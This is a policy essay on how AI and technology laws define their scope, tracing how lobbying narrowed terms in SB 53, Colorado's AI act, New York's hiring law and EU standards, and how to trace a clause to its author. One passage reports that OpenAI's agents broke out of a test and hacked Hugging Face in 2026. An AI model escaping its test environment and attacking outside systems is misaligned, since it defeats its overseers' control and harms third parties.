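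The problem will grow if algorithms keep improving. Suppose, as a hypothetical rate, that each year developers need only a third as much computing power to reach a given level of ability. A model that takes 3 × 10^26 operations in 2026 could then be matched in 2027 with 1 × 10^26, which is not "greater than" the threshold. Matching a model that takes 10^27 operations would require only 10^26 after a little over two years, since 3^2.1 is about 10. Any steady improvement would eventually have the same effect, though a slower rate would take longer.

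The case for a compute threshold is still fairly strong. A developer knows roughly how much computing power a training run will use before it starts, so it can prepare its safety framework in time, whereas nobody knows exactly what a model can do until people test it. Training at this scale costs tens of millions of dollars or more, so the threshold exempts nearly all small companies without anyone having to list them. Inspectors can check compute use against records of chip purchases and cloud bills. A number is also harder to dispute than a phrase such as "models that pose serious risks", which any developer could claim didn't describe its own model. *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, from the libertarian think tank Reason Foundation, credits SB 53's compute and revenue thresholds with creating a "clear and narrow scope", though it thinks the definition of a frontier model could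 be better.

A test of dangerous abilities would measure what the law is meant to address, but the developer usually runs the test and will find less if it tests less thoroughly. Kaplan's article discusses another option, pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed in November that laboratories use loss and other measures to set limits that they would not cross until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Loss reflects better algorithms as well as more computing power, but it would miss any ability that a model gained in the second stage, reinforcement learning. The FRONTIER Act's count at least tries to include that stage.

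Compute therefore works best as a first filter, provided that someone can adjust the threshold and the bill has another way to cover dangerous models below it. Congress could, for example, keep 10^26 as the test for who is a frontier developer, but apply the reporting duties to the most capable models of any company in the top tier, whatever the models' size. This would create some extra paperwork for models that turn out to be harmless, but only for companies with billions in revenue.

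President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used the 10^26 figure, and the state laws use it too, so it does not look like a favor to today's developers. The figure has become outdated, and section 3(f) would speed that up.

### How SB 53 became narrower

California's legislature left an unusually clear record of who pressed for changes as it narrowed SB 53's definitions. The bill at first defined a large developer by computing power alone. Lawmakers then added a requirement of at least $100 million in annual revenue to spare smaller start-ups, according to an earlier Assembly committee analysis. By September 2025 they had raised the figure to $500 million. The committee's final analysis lists this increase among several amendments made "to address opposition concerns". Other amendments excluded foundation models below the compute threshold and removed the attorney general's power to adjust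 the definition of a covered developer by regulation.

The analysis lists Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action as the bill's sponsors and Anthropic as a supporter. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and TechNet, another technology trade group, said they would oppose it unless the legislature amended it. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) also attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. The analysis is good evidence that industry pressure narrowed the definitions, but it does not match each change to a group, so it is not good evidence of who proposed the $500 million figure.

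One of the less noticeable amendments to California's SB 53 turned out to matter most. The legislature narrowed "critical safety incident", the term that decides what developers must report, so that theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. In 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The injury condition is the most likely reason, since the hack apparently injured nobody. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, then asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

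The FRONTIER Act borrows much of this definition but leaves out the injury condition. "Loss of control" of a frontier model is enough, so a similar escape would probably be reportable if the model was trained with more than 10^26 operations. Applying both definitions to one real event will teach a reader more than comparing the texts word by word.

### "Motor vehicle manufacturer"

SB 53's opponents wanted fewer companies covered, whereas in 2016 General Motors wanted a definition that would let it into a market and keep some of its rivals out. It had invested $500 million in the ride-hailing firm Lyft that January and then bought Cruise, a self-driving start-up. It backed a Michigan bill that let a "motor vehicle manufacturer" offer the public rides in a fleet of driverless cars. The bill defined a manufacturer as a company that had already made and sold cars in the United States that were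 certified to meet federal safety standards. Google and Uber did not qualify because they were fitting their technology to other companies' cars.

Although worded like an ordinary safety rule, the definition excluded companies for not being in the car business, which is a poor measure of whether their driverless cars were safe. The argument for it was that carmakers already answer to federal regulators for defects and recalls, so a state that lets only them run driverless fleets knows whom to hold responsible. But a state could get the same assurance by requiring any operator to use certified cars and carry enough insurance.

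Google and Uber objected, and lawmakers widened the definition of a manufacturer before Governor Rick Snyder signed the bill in December 2016. A company outside the traditional industry could now qualify if it had made certified automated vehicles, had tested them for at least a million miles on public roads, and had $10 million in insurance or an equivalent. Google, which had objected most strongly, had passed two million miles of testing that autumn, so the mileage condition was no obstacle to it, but a new start-up would have needed years to meet it.

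Similar bills appeared in other states in 2017, including Georgia, Tennessee, Illinois and Maryland. By then the companies these bills would have shut out were watching for the phrase. Georgia's 2017 law did not limit driverless vehicles to carmakers.

### "Transportation network company"

Uber and Lyft instead sought a category of their own. Cities limited the number of taxis and set their fares, and officials in many cities regarded the new services as illegal taxis. In 2013 California's Public Utilities Commission created the "transportation network company", an organization that uses an app to connect passengers with drivers who use their personal vehicles. The commission imposed insurance, background-check and inspection rules but not the taxi rules. Colorado passed the first state statute of this kind in 2014, and most other states followed within a few years, usually with the companies'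 support.

Whether a company was a "transportation network company" or a taxi company determined which rules applied to it. Many of the state definitions also included a statement that the company does not "control, direct or manage" the drivers or their cars, except where a written contract says so. Courts often decide whether a worker is an employee by asking how much control the company has. The statement therefore helps a company argue that its drivers are contractors with no right to overtime pay, even though it is in the definitions and doesn't mention employment. Some of the statutes address drivers' status openly in another section, where opponents can find it more easily.

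The category also helped the companies escape city rules. In May 2016 voters in Austin, Texas, kept a requirement for fingerprint checks of drivers, after Uber and Lyft spent more than $8 million campaigning against it. Both companies left the city. A year later the Texas legislature defined transportation network companies, put them under state regulation and barred cities from adding their own rules. Both then returned. The preemption clause would have been far less useful to them without a definition that described their business so exactly.

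There was a reasonable case for the new category, because rules written for cars hailed on the street do not suit an app that records each trip and driver. Legislators could have debated the drivers' status separately.

### "Broker"

Congress wanted the 2021 infrastructure act to make cryptocurrency exchanges report their customers' trades to the tax authorities, as stockbrokers do. The Joint Committee on Taxation expected the change to raise about $28 billion over ten years. Senator Rob Portman, an Ohio Republican, led the work on the provision, which extended the definition of "broker" to anyone who, for payment, is responsible for regularly providing "any service effectuating transfers of digital assets on behalf of another person".

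An exchange clearly meets this definition. Cryptocurrency companies and advocacy groups then checked whether it also covered other businesses. Miners, whose computers add transactions to a shared ledger, are paid, work regularly and help carry out transfers for other people, so they arguably met every condition. But they do not know the names of the people whose transactions they process and could not have filed the reports. Some software developers faced a similar risk.

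Senators Ron Wyden, Cynthia Lummis and Pat Toomey proposed to exclude miners, developers and makers of digital wallets. Portman and Senator Mark Warner offered a narrower exclusion. The two sides reached a compromise on August 9, 2021, but by then the Senate could add it only by unanimous consent. Senator Richard Shelby of Alabama objected after his colleagues blocked an unrelated amendment on defense spending. The original wording passed the next day and became law in November, though the Treasury and Congress later limited whom it covered.

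The industry first saw the wording only days before the vote. It noticed the problem and had support from senators in both parties, but failed to get the clause changed in time. The sponsors probably did not intend to regulate miners, and a drafter who applied step 4 to a single miner would have seen the difficulty.

### "Consequential decision" and "substantial factor"

Colorado's 2024 AI act aimed to prevent discrimination by AI systems that help make important decisions about people. Its duties applied to "high-risk" systems, which made a "consequential decision" or were a "substantial factor" in making one. The act defined consequential decisions with a long but fairly clear list, covering those with a material effect on whether, or on what terms, a person got education, a job, a loan, an essential government service, health care, housing, insurance or legal help.

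The definition of "substantial factor" set a lower bar than the phrase suggests. It covered anything generated by an AI system that assisted in making the decision and was "capable of altering the outcome". Suppose a landlord uses AI software to score applicants from 1 to 100, and an employee reads the scores along with references and pay slips before choosing. The system would be covered even if the employee nearly always ignored the score, because the score assists in the decision and could change it.

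Other drafters set a higher threshold. California's AB 331, a 2023 bill that did not pass, covered tools that were a "controlling factor" in a decision. Under that phrase, the landlord could argue that the employee made the final decision, and companies could avoid the law by having someone approve every score. Colorado's wording prevented this, but it also covered many modest tools, and businesses could not easily tell which ones.

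The sponsor, Senate majority leader Robert Rodriguez, had worked on the text with legislators from other states who were drafting similar bills. Business groups and technology companies wanted the act to cover fewer systems and impose lighter duties, while consumer and labor groups defended the broad wording. Governor Jared Polis signed the act in May 2024 but asked legislators to revise it before it took effect in February 2026. Talks broke down in a special session in August 2025, largely over how developers and the businesses that use their systems should share liability, and the legislature only postponed the effective date to June 30, 2026.

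In May 2026, weeks before the act was due to take effect, legislators replaced it with SB 189, so no company ever had to comply with the 2024 definitions. SB 189 takes effect in January 2027. It keeps the term "consequential decision" but covers technology that "materially influences" one, and it relies more on notices and explanations than on the earlier act's broad duty to prevent discrimination. Whether "materially influences" covers the landlord's score will depend on how much the score has to affect the decision, which was also the dispute over "substantial factor".

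## Finding what the bill leaves others to define

A legislature that cannot agree on how to define a phrase like Colorado's "materially influences" can leave the definition to someone else. It may tell an agency to write regulations, rely on a private standards body, or require companies to follow "best practice" and let the industry decide what that means. If it does none of these, the companies bound by the law interpret the phrase first, because they must decide whether to comply before any regulator or court reviews their conduct.

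Companies usually have more influence over these later decisions than over the bill itself. They employ the people who understand the technology, and they can pay someone to attend meetings for years, while an advocacy group may have one person covering a dozen subjects. Reporters who cover a bill's vote seldom cover the second hearing on a draft definition. So Culpepper's argument that business does best when voters are not watching applies even more strongly to a rulemaking than to a clause in a bill.

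### Gaps in the FRONTIER Act

To find these handovers, search a bill for phrases such as "by regulation", "as determined by", "appropriate", "widely accepted" and "best practices". Then work out who will fill each gap and whether outsiders will be able to watch. The FRONTIER Act leaves at least six important matters open:

| Provision | What it leaves open | Who decides | Public comment? |
|---|---|---|---|
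| 3(b) | Minimum contents of a developer's risk framework | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | Yes |
| 3(c) | How outside verifiers judge a developer | Each verifier proposes a method and the Under Secretary approves it | On the licensing rules |
| 3(d) | Which changes to a model are "substantial" | Under Secretary | Yes |
| 4(a)(2)(A) | Which approaches are "widely-accepted" | Mostly the industry and standards bodies | No |
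| 4(a)(2)(B) | How much risk is too much | Each developer | No |
| 4(c) | Which auditing methods are "generally accepted" | Mostly auditors | No |

Section 3(a) requires notice and comment for every regulation, so the Commerce Department would have to publish a draft, let anyone respond and explain its final choice. Companies could still lobby officials in private, but a court could review the department's reasons. The department's choices under section 3(d) would also carry weight in court, because that section tells it to fill a particular gap. In 2024 the Supreme Court told judges not to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, but they must still respect such instructions from Congress.

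The deadlines favor whoever has a draft ready. The Under Secretary, whose job does not exist yet, would have 180 days to write the rules on frameworks, verifiers and modifications. Large developers would have to publish their frameworks a year after enactment even if the rules are late. In that case the companies would write the first frameworks without any federal minimum, and officials might then treat those frameworks as normal practice.

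The phrase "widely-accepted" in section 4(a) is easier to miss because it doesn't mention an agency. A large developer must explain how its framework incorporates "widely-accepted national, international, and industry approaches". Only a handful of companies train models of this size, so whatever they all do is the industry approach. Several of them already publish joint guidance through the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. If every member tested for biological weapons but not for loss of control, each could cite the others' practice to justify the omission. The Under Secretary could prevent this by listing the approaches that count, because the section 3(b) rules must address every item in section 4(a).

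Each developer also chooses the risk thresholds in its own framework, and the yearly audit under section 4(c) checks only whether the developer followed that framework. A developer with lax thresholds could pass every year. The licensed verifiers would judge whether a framework is adequate, but only the very large developers have to hire one.

### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144, enacted in 2021, requires employers who screen candidates with an automated tool to get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary of the results and notify the candidates. It applies only to tools used "to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making", according to the definition quoted in Inside Privacy's *NYC Artificial Intelligence Rule to Take Effect July 5, 2023*. A score that a recruiter reads alongside a résumé seems to assist a decision, perhaps substantially.

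The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection gave the phrase a much narrower meaning in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). Under the rule, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways. If an employer gives an algorithm's score 40% of the weight, an interview 40% and references 20%, the law does not apply, because the score does not outweigh the interview. The law would apply if the employer moved one percentage point from the interview to the score.

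The department published two drafts and held a hearing on each. Employers, employment agencies, law firms, software developers and advocacy groups commented. After the first round the department changed the definition of a covered tool "to ensure greater focus", and after the second it widened the list of technologies that count. Its notice does not link either change to a commenter, so it does not show who asked for the narrower definition.

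Wright and colleagues (2024) tested the result in *Null Compliance*. Student investigators checked 391 employers and found that 18 had posted an audit and 13 a notice to candidates. The title refers to how hard these numbers are to interpret. Because employers decide for themselves whether their tools meet the definition, an outsider cannot tell whether an employer with no audit is breaking the law, has no such tool, or has decided that its tool falls just outside the definition.

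Later findings suggest that the definition was only part of the problem. The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement for July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one violation. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a compliance guide, reports that the Comptroller's staff found 17 potential violations that the department had missed, so better inspection could find more even under the narrow rule. The department has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

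The department also left part of its task to others. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rule leaves auditors, or some future standards body, to decide how to get access to an algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The rule requires auditors to calculate an impact ratio, which is one group's selection or scoring rate divided by that of the most successful group, but it does not set a passing score. In the department's hypothetical example, a "culture fit" tool gives white applicants a ratio of 0.58, and nothing in the example suggests that the employer must stop using it.

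### California's privacy rules

California voters approved a privacy measure in 2020 that told a new agency, the California Privacy Protection Agency, to write rules on "automated decisionmaking technology". People would be able to opt out of it and find out how businesses used it. The statute did not define the term, and the agency's definition became narrower with each major draft. The last column applies each version to the landlord from the Colorado example, whose employee reads an AI score before choosing a tenant:

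| Version | Test | Does it cover the score? |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 draft | Facilitates a human decision "in whole or in part" | Yes |
| November 2024 draft | Replaces or "substantially facilitates" the decision, as a "key factor" | Only if the score is a key factor |
| 2025 final rule | Replaces or "substantially replaces" the decision | Not if the employee is properly involved |

National Law Review's *California's Privacy Regulator Had Busy November* describes the first two tests. Faegre Drinker's *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology* quotes the third, under which the employee must know how to interpret the score, analyze it with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

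CalMatters' *California regulator weakens AI rules* (2025) reports that business groups, state lawmakers and Governor Gavin Newsom all pressed the agency to narrow the rules. Newsom wrote to the agency in April 2025, about a week after nearly 30 unions and digital rights groups had urged it not to weaken them, and the board voted unanimously for a weaker draft soon afterwards. The agency's former director had said that businesses and their representatives made 90% of the comments before it held listening sessions around the state. Two officials whom consumer groups saw as allies, including the board member who led the drafting, had recently left.

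Agency staff estimated that the changes would cut businesses' first-year costs from $834 million to $143 million, and that 90% of the businesses originally covered would no longer have to comply. The definition of automated decisions accounted for only part of this, because the same vote also removed behavioral advertising (ads targeted using profiles of people's online activity) from the rules.

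Companies got only some of the changes they asked for. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *FSOR Appendix B* summarizes comments on the revised draft and answers them. Some commenters wanted the rules to cover only fully automated systems, and others wanted an exemption for the search software that recruiters use. The agency refused both requests but accepted a change on profiling. Commenters had complained that the draft seemed to treat all profiling as automated decisionmaking, and one proposed covering only profiling that "replaces or substantially replaces human decisionmaking". The agency replied that no clarification was necessary, but it added almost exactly those words.

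Other commenters warned that businesses would put a person in the process for show, as they said employers had done in New York. The agency answered that a reviewer who doesn't analyze the output doesn't count, and that a business cannot "self-certify out of coverage". This test is stricter than New York's, which depends only on the weight given to the score. In both places, however, the business first decides whether the rules apply to it, and someone would have to inspect its hiring or lending process to show that it was wrong.

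### The European Union's AI standards

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or education, to have risk management, data governance and human oversight, but it leaves most of the detail to "harmonised standards". The European Commission asks private standards organizations to write these, reviews the result and publishes a reference to it. A company that follows a published standard gets a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities treat it as complying with the law. Two organizations, CEN and CENELEC, set up a joint committee, JTC 21, to write the AI standards.

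They do not publish a list of members. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025), by a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying in Brussels, identified 143 people who appeared to be involved, mostly from their LinkedIn profiles:

| Affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
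| Other | 29 | 20% |

The list is incomplete, since the European Commission put the total at more than 200, and people who advertise their work online may not be typical. In January 2025 the Commission told the group that industry "still represents the majority of participants". The Commission later cited a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The two counts used different samples, and some consultants may have described themselves as independent. Consultants do not have to disclose their clients, so nobody outside the committee can determine whether industry has a majority.

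Counting members may also understate the biggest companies' influence. National standards bodies cast the votes, and a multinational can join the body in every country where it has an office. One anonymous expert told Corporate Europe Observatory about seven people from different countries who supported the same view and turned out to have "the same line manager". Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations. The four organizations that the EU funds to represent small businesses, consumers, workers and the environment can attend but not vote. The small-business group does, however, chair the working group on risk management.

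A dispute over the word "risk" delayed JTC 21's work on quality management by more than a year. According to an expert on the committee, large US technology companies wanted JTC 21 to adopt an existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, which a Microsoft employee had edited. That standard defines risk as risk to the organization, so a company could have weighed harm to people's rights against lost profit. The Commission ruled the standard unsuitable for the AI Act.

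Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions. In her decision of November 25, 2026, she found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission reviews the standards properly, but urged it to press the standards bodies to be more open (summarized in European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026).

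#### The code of practice

For general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, the AI Act relies on a voluntary code of practice until standards are ready. Independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, chaired the drafting, and almost 1,000 organizations and individuals expressed interest in taking part. Corporate Europe Observatory reported that model developers also attended workshops with the chairs that other participants did not attend.

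The first draft of the code, in November 2024, listed six systemic risks, including large-scale discrimination and the use of models to automate AI research. The final code, of July 2025, lists four that developers must always assess: cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Developers had more chances than civil society groups to press for changes, but that does not show they asked for this one. Most leading US developers signed the code, but Meta refused.

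#### The simplification package

The standards were late, which gave companies an argument for delaying the law. In July 2025 executives of more than forty European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. On November 19, 2025 the Commission proposed a "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to simplify EU technology law. Under the proposal, the high-risk rules would have started only after standards and other guidance were available, subject to a final deadline. For uses such as hiring, that deadline was December 2027, sixteen months later than planned. In the 2026 negotiations, the European Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead.

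The first version would have let a private committee's progress help decide when a public law took effect. Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected large companies of deliberately slowing the committee, but they offered no direct proof. Companies that preferred no rules would have had little reason to hurry, though writing the first standards on AI and fundamental rights by consensus would have been slow anyway.

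The package also proposed that companies would no longer have to register a system in one of the Act's high-risk categories if they had judged it not to be high-risk. Without registration, outsiders would have the same difficulty as the researchers in New York, who could not tell an exempt employer from one that was ignoring the law. The Council, which represents the member governments, wanted to keep the duty.

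### The case for leaving terms open

The best defense of these handovers is that legislators do not know enough to write the details. The Commission told the Ombudsman that turning legal requirements into technical specifications takes industry expertise, and that companies are the main users of the standards. Nobody can write a useful test for stolen model weights without knowing how developers store them, and most of the people who know work for developers.

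Terms fixed in a statute also go out of date, and correcting them is slow. Colorado needed two years and a special session to replace its 2024 definitions. The Under Secretary could repair the FRONTIER Act's circular definition of "substantial modification" by regulation more easily than Congress could by passing a new act. But an agency can do this only if it has the power to both broaden and narrow a definition, and section 3(f) withholds that power for the coverage thresholds.

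This defense is much stronger for questions of measurement than for questions of how much harm to accept. Engineers can say how to detect bias in a hiring tool, but they have no special authority to decide how much bias is tolerable. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organization, found that EU lawmakers expected technical standards to settle legal and political questions that the standards were unlikely to resolve. The FRONTIER Act leaves a similar question to verifiers, who must check for "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill gives no method for comparing the two, so a verifier who expected AI to cure many diseases could accept a great deal of risk.

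Companies' expertise is also less of a problem when the government has expertise of its own. About a dozen Commission officials and scientists reviewed all the draft AI standards in February 2025 and found gaps in them, and the Commission knew enough to reject ISO/IEC 42001. New York's department, by contrast, missed violations that the Comptroller's staff found in the same 32 companies. A bill that delegates its definitions should therefore fund staff to check them. It could also require any company that uses a tool but considers itself exempt to file a one-page explanation, which would cost little and let outsiders distinguish exemption from evasion.

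## Tracing a clause to its author

When California's privacy agency narrowed its rule on automated decisions, it published the comment that had proposed almost the same words. Congress publishes nothing comparable. Lobbyists do not have to disclose the drafts they give lawmakers, so the public usually sees one only if somebody leaks it, as NPR noted in *When Lobbyists Literally Write the Bill*, its story on Citigroup and the 2013 derivatives bill. Members may not know about the drafts either. Representative Daniel Kildee, a Michigan Democrat, voted for the Citigroup bill in committee and later against it on the floor. He said nobody had told him before the committee vote how much of it the bank had written.

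An outsider can still often find out where a clause came from, or at least rule out some suspects. These steps start with the cheapest:

1. Compare successive versions of the bill to find out when the wording first appeared.
2. Compare the wording with letters, testimony, model bills and older statutes.
3. Check lobbying reports, travel disclosures and the properties of any files.
4. Request records from public offices.
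5. Ask the sponsor.

### Comparing versions

Congress.gov keeps each published version of a bill but not discussion drafts, so drafts are worth saving when sponsors post them. If wording first appears or disappears in a bill's third version, somebody probably proposed the change after the second. The words "continue in effect", for example, disappeared from the FRONTIER Act's preemption clause between the June draft and the July bill. The seven weeks of comments in between are the first place to look for a request to drop them.

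The same method works across bills. The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft bill both set the bar for a catastrophe at the same height: it must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. Because an AI company's draft contains this threshold, a reader might suspect that AI companies invented it. Its history points elsewhere:

| Text | People killed or seriously hurt | Damage |
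|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | "Mass casualties" | At least $500 million |
| New York RAISE Act as first passed, June 2025 | 100 or more | At least $1 billion |
| California SB 53, September 2025 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion |
| RAISE Act as amended in 2026 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion |
| Anthropic's draft, October 2026 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion |

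New York changed its figure from 100 to 50 after California had enacted its own, which is good evidence that New York copied California and not the reverse. Illinois passed a largely similar law after that.

The words around the numbers are even better evidence. In the bill that Obernolte and Trahan introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, a catastrophic risk can arise from a model that acts without meaningful human oversight and does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, "including such theft by false pretense". SB 53 has the same list with nearly the same ending. Theft by false pretenses is a category in California's criminal law and an odd detail for a federal bill about disasters, so somebody probably copied the whole definition. The bill also repeats, word for word, SB 53's 26-word exclusion for information already public.

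California's definition covers a model that gives "expert-level assistance" with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The federal bill's definition covers "assistance that is not publicly available" and adds cyber weapons. It is hard to tell whom the first change favors, since the federal wording would cover simple help that nobody can find online but might not cover an expert summary of public sources. Because the numbers came from California, the place to look for a company's influence on the federal definition is in requests for these two changes.

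The sponsors of California's SB 53 were advocacy groups. That doesn't show who chose the number 50, but it does make the figure's appearance in a later bill poor evidence that industry wrote that bill. A text comparison would also rate Anthropic's draft as a close match to California's law, although the draft uses the figures for a different purpose.

Working from the texts themselves is also important because news reports can be inconsistent. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) gives the threshold as more than 50 people in its headline and 50 or more in its text.

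### Counting shared words

Any two documents on the same subject share some wording, so a comparison should measure how much they share beyond what most lawyers would have written. Suppose a bill contains a 60-word clause, and a company had sent the committee a letter proposing something similar. A common method divides the clause into 56 overlapping five-word sequences (words 1 to 5, words 2 to 6, and so on). If 42 of them also appear in the letter, the overlap is 75%.

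That figure overstates the connection, because statutes are full of stock phrases such as "for the purposes of this section". A search of older statutes finds 30 of the 42 matching sequences and none of the clause's other sequences. Excluding those 30 leaves 26 distinctive sequences in the clause, and the letter contains 12 of them, or 46%.

The distribution of the 12 matching sequences matters more than the percentage. If they are consecutive, the clause and the letter share a run of 16 words that no older statute contains, and two people very rarely write the same 16 words by chance. If they are scattered in ones and twos, each may just be a technical term with a few ordinary words around it. The 14 distinctive sequences that do not match are weak evidence that the company had no part in the clause, because changing a single word can break five sequences, so three small edits could account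 for all 14.

If the 12 matching words are consecutive, the two documents are almost certainly related, but the company may not have written the clause. Its letter might be quoting an earlier draft of the bill, so a letter that predates the first draft is much stronger evidence of authorship than a later one. Both texts might also have copied a third, such as another state's bill. One good check is to run the same comparison on letters from groups on the other side. If a consumer group's letter contains the same words, both groups are probably quoting the committee.

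Even if the company wrote the words, the sponsor may have wanted the same policy and used the text to save time, as the subsidy model predicts. A low score does not rule out the company's influence either, because its lobbyist may have explained the idea over the phone and left an aide to write it.

Counts of shared text also differ in how much judgment they involve. The New York Times reported in May 2013 that Citigroup's recommendations were reflected in "more than 70 lines" of the 85-line bill H.R. 992, according to Americans for Financial Reform's *Bank Lobbyists Help Write Financial Bills* (2013). A reporter has to decide which lines reflect a recommendation, so this count does not mean that Citigroup wrote about 82% of the bill's words. Less judgment is needed for the two paragraphs that lawmakers copied almost word for word from a draft Citigroup had prepared with other large banks,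 because anyone with both documents can check the match. The case is unusually strong because reporters had that draft and did not have to infer its contents from a letter.

### Searching thousands of bills

The political scientist Amy McKay has matched lobbyists' letters to amendments on a single health bill, but the same approach can cover whole legislatures. In 2019 USA Today, The Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity published a two-year investigation of model bills. Reporters collected more than 2,100 models from interest groups' websites, news coverage and interviews, and the two newspapers compared them with nearly a million bills from 2010 to October 2018. They found at least 10,000 bills that lawmakers had copied almost entirely from a model. More than 4,000 of those bills benefited industry, and more than 2,100 became law.

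The Center for Public Integrity's *About this report* describes the method. The computer first reduced words to their roots, so that "walks" and "walking" counted as the same word. It compared a model with a bill only if they had a keyword in common, and scored the pair only if they also shared a string of at least six words. The score, out of 100, depended on the length of the longest shared string, the number of shared strings of five or more words, and the number of shared strings of ten or more words. The reporters counted only bills that scored 80 or higher. They estimated that another 10,000 bills with lower scores were probably copies too, and a bill that borrowed an idea in new words would not have scored at all. The total is therefore more likely too low than too high, at least for the models they had.

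Collections of model bills are incomplete because many groups keep theirs private. One private model was a bill on automated decision tools from Workday, a large maker of human resources software. The Record obtained a copy marked confidential, and its article *How software giant Workday is driving state legislation to regulate AI* reported closely matching language in bills that lawmakers in six states had introduced between January 8 and February 15, 2024. All of those bills had a version of a line limiting them to tools that a company had developed, marketed or modified to be "the controlling factor" in a decision. An employer could avoid the law by saying that a person made the final choice.

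The sponsors described Workday's role differently. Senator James Maroney of Connecticut said he had considered Workday's ideas after its executives sent him the model. Representative Clyde Shavers of Washington said he had worked with Workday and other technology companies. In California, Assembly Member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's press release quoted a Workday lobbyist who was "pleased to have contributed" to her bill, so the company's role was public.

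Workday said it had not lobbied on AI governance in Rhode Island or Illinois, where similar wording also appeared. That may well be true, because legislators copy one another, and a company's text can spread without further lobbying once it is in one or two bills. Shavers had talked to a California legislator about her bill. Maroney ran a working group of lawmakers from many states, and a Workday executive presented to the group on March 1.

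Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy*, tested these findings with a different method. They gathered 1,804 state and federal bills on AI, introduced between January 2023 and mid-April 2025, and compared each with three model bills, sentence by sentence. Their measure depends on how many insertions and deletions it takes to turn one sentence into another. They called a bill highly similar to a model if at least ten of the model's sentences, each with ten or more words, scored 80% or higher:

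| Model bill | Highly similar bills |
|---|---|
| Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law | 12 |
| Workday | 9 |
| American Legislative Exchange Council | 4 |

Advocacy groups also supply text. The closest match was the federal AI Civil Rights Act of 2024, which followed the Lawyers' Committee's model almost sentence by sentence but left out the model's section on data security. The American Civil Liberties Union published the study with researchers at Brown University. It had endorsed that act, and one of its lawyers had criticized Workday's model to The Record. The organization therefore has a side in this dispute, but it described its method in enough detail for others to repeat the study.

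The results largely agreed with The Record's, but they added an Oklahoma bill and left out Connecticut's, which fell below the cut-off even though its sponsor had confirmed receiving Workday's text. One possible reason is that Pham and colleagues used only the latest version of each bill, and Maroney was still revising his when The Record examined it. A single copied definition can also matter a great deal even if it is far shorter than ten sentences.

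Other choices in the study could cause it to miss a copied clause. The researchers left out about 89 bills with budget terms in their titles, so a similar search could miss an AI clause in a budget bill, which is where Congress put the 2025 moratorium. They also cut every bill of more than 5,000 words down to the passages around AI terms. Some important edits barely change the similarity score. Adding "not" to a 100-character sentence reverses its meaning but leaves the score above 95%. Nick Allard, a longtime lobbyist, told NPR that sometimes a client wants only two words changed, or a "not" inserted.

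Neither The Record's comparison nor the sentence scores can show that Workday wrote the "controlling factor" line first. California's AB 331, which Bauer-Kahan introduced in 2023, already covered tools that were "a controlling factor" in a decision, and three of the nine bills that resemble Workday's model also date from 2023. Workday may have contributed to AB 331 or based its model on it. But Workday's model has "the" in place of "a", which would exempt a tool that was one of two controlling factors. A person tracing the clause should therefore look for the first document with "the controlling factor".

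### Disclosures and the staff trip to Austin

Federal lobbying reports are published quarterly and are free to search. They list the issues and bills a company lobbied on, how much it spent and which chambers it contacted, but not which offices it contacted or what wording it proposed. They are most useful for finding connections that nobody mentioned. In California, a marketing firm called Ruh Global opposed a bill that would have required companies to get consent before keeping voice recordings, saying it would hurt disabled people. The firm's head said she had never worked with Amazon. According to Reuters' *How Amazon's lobbyists are killing U.S. consumer privacy protections* (2021), Amazon's quarterly report then listed a $30,000 payment to the firm, and she apologized for the mistake. She and Amazon said the firm had opposed the bill before they worked together.

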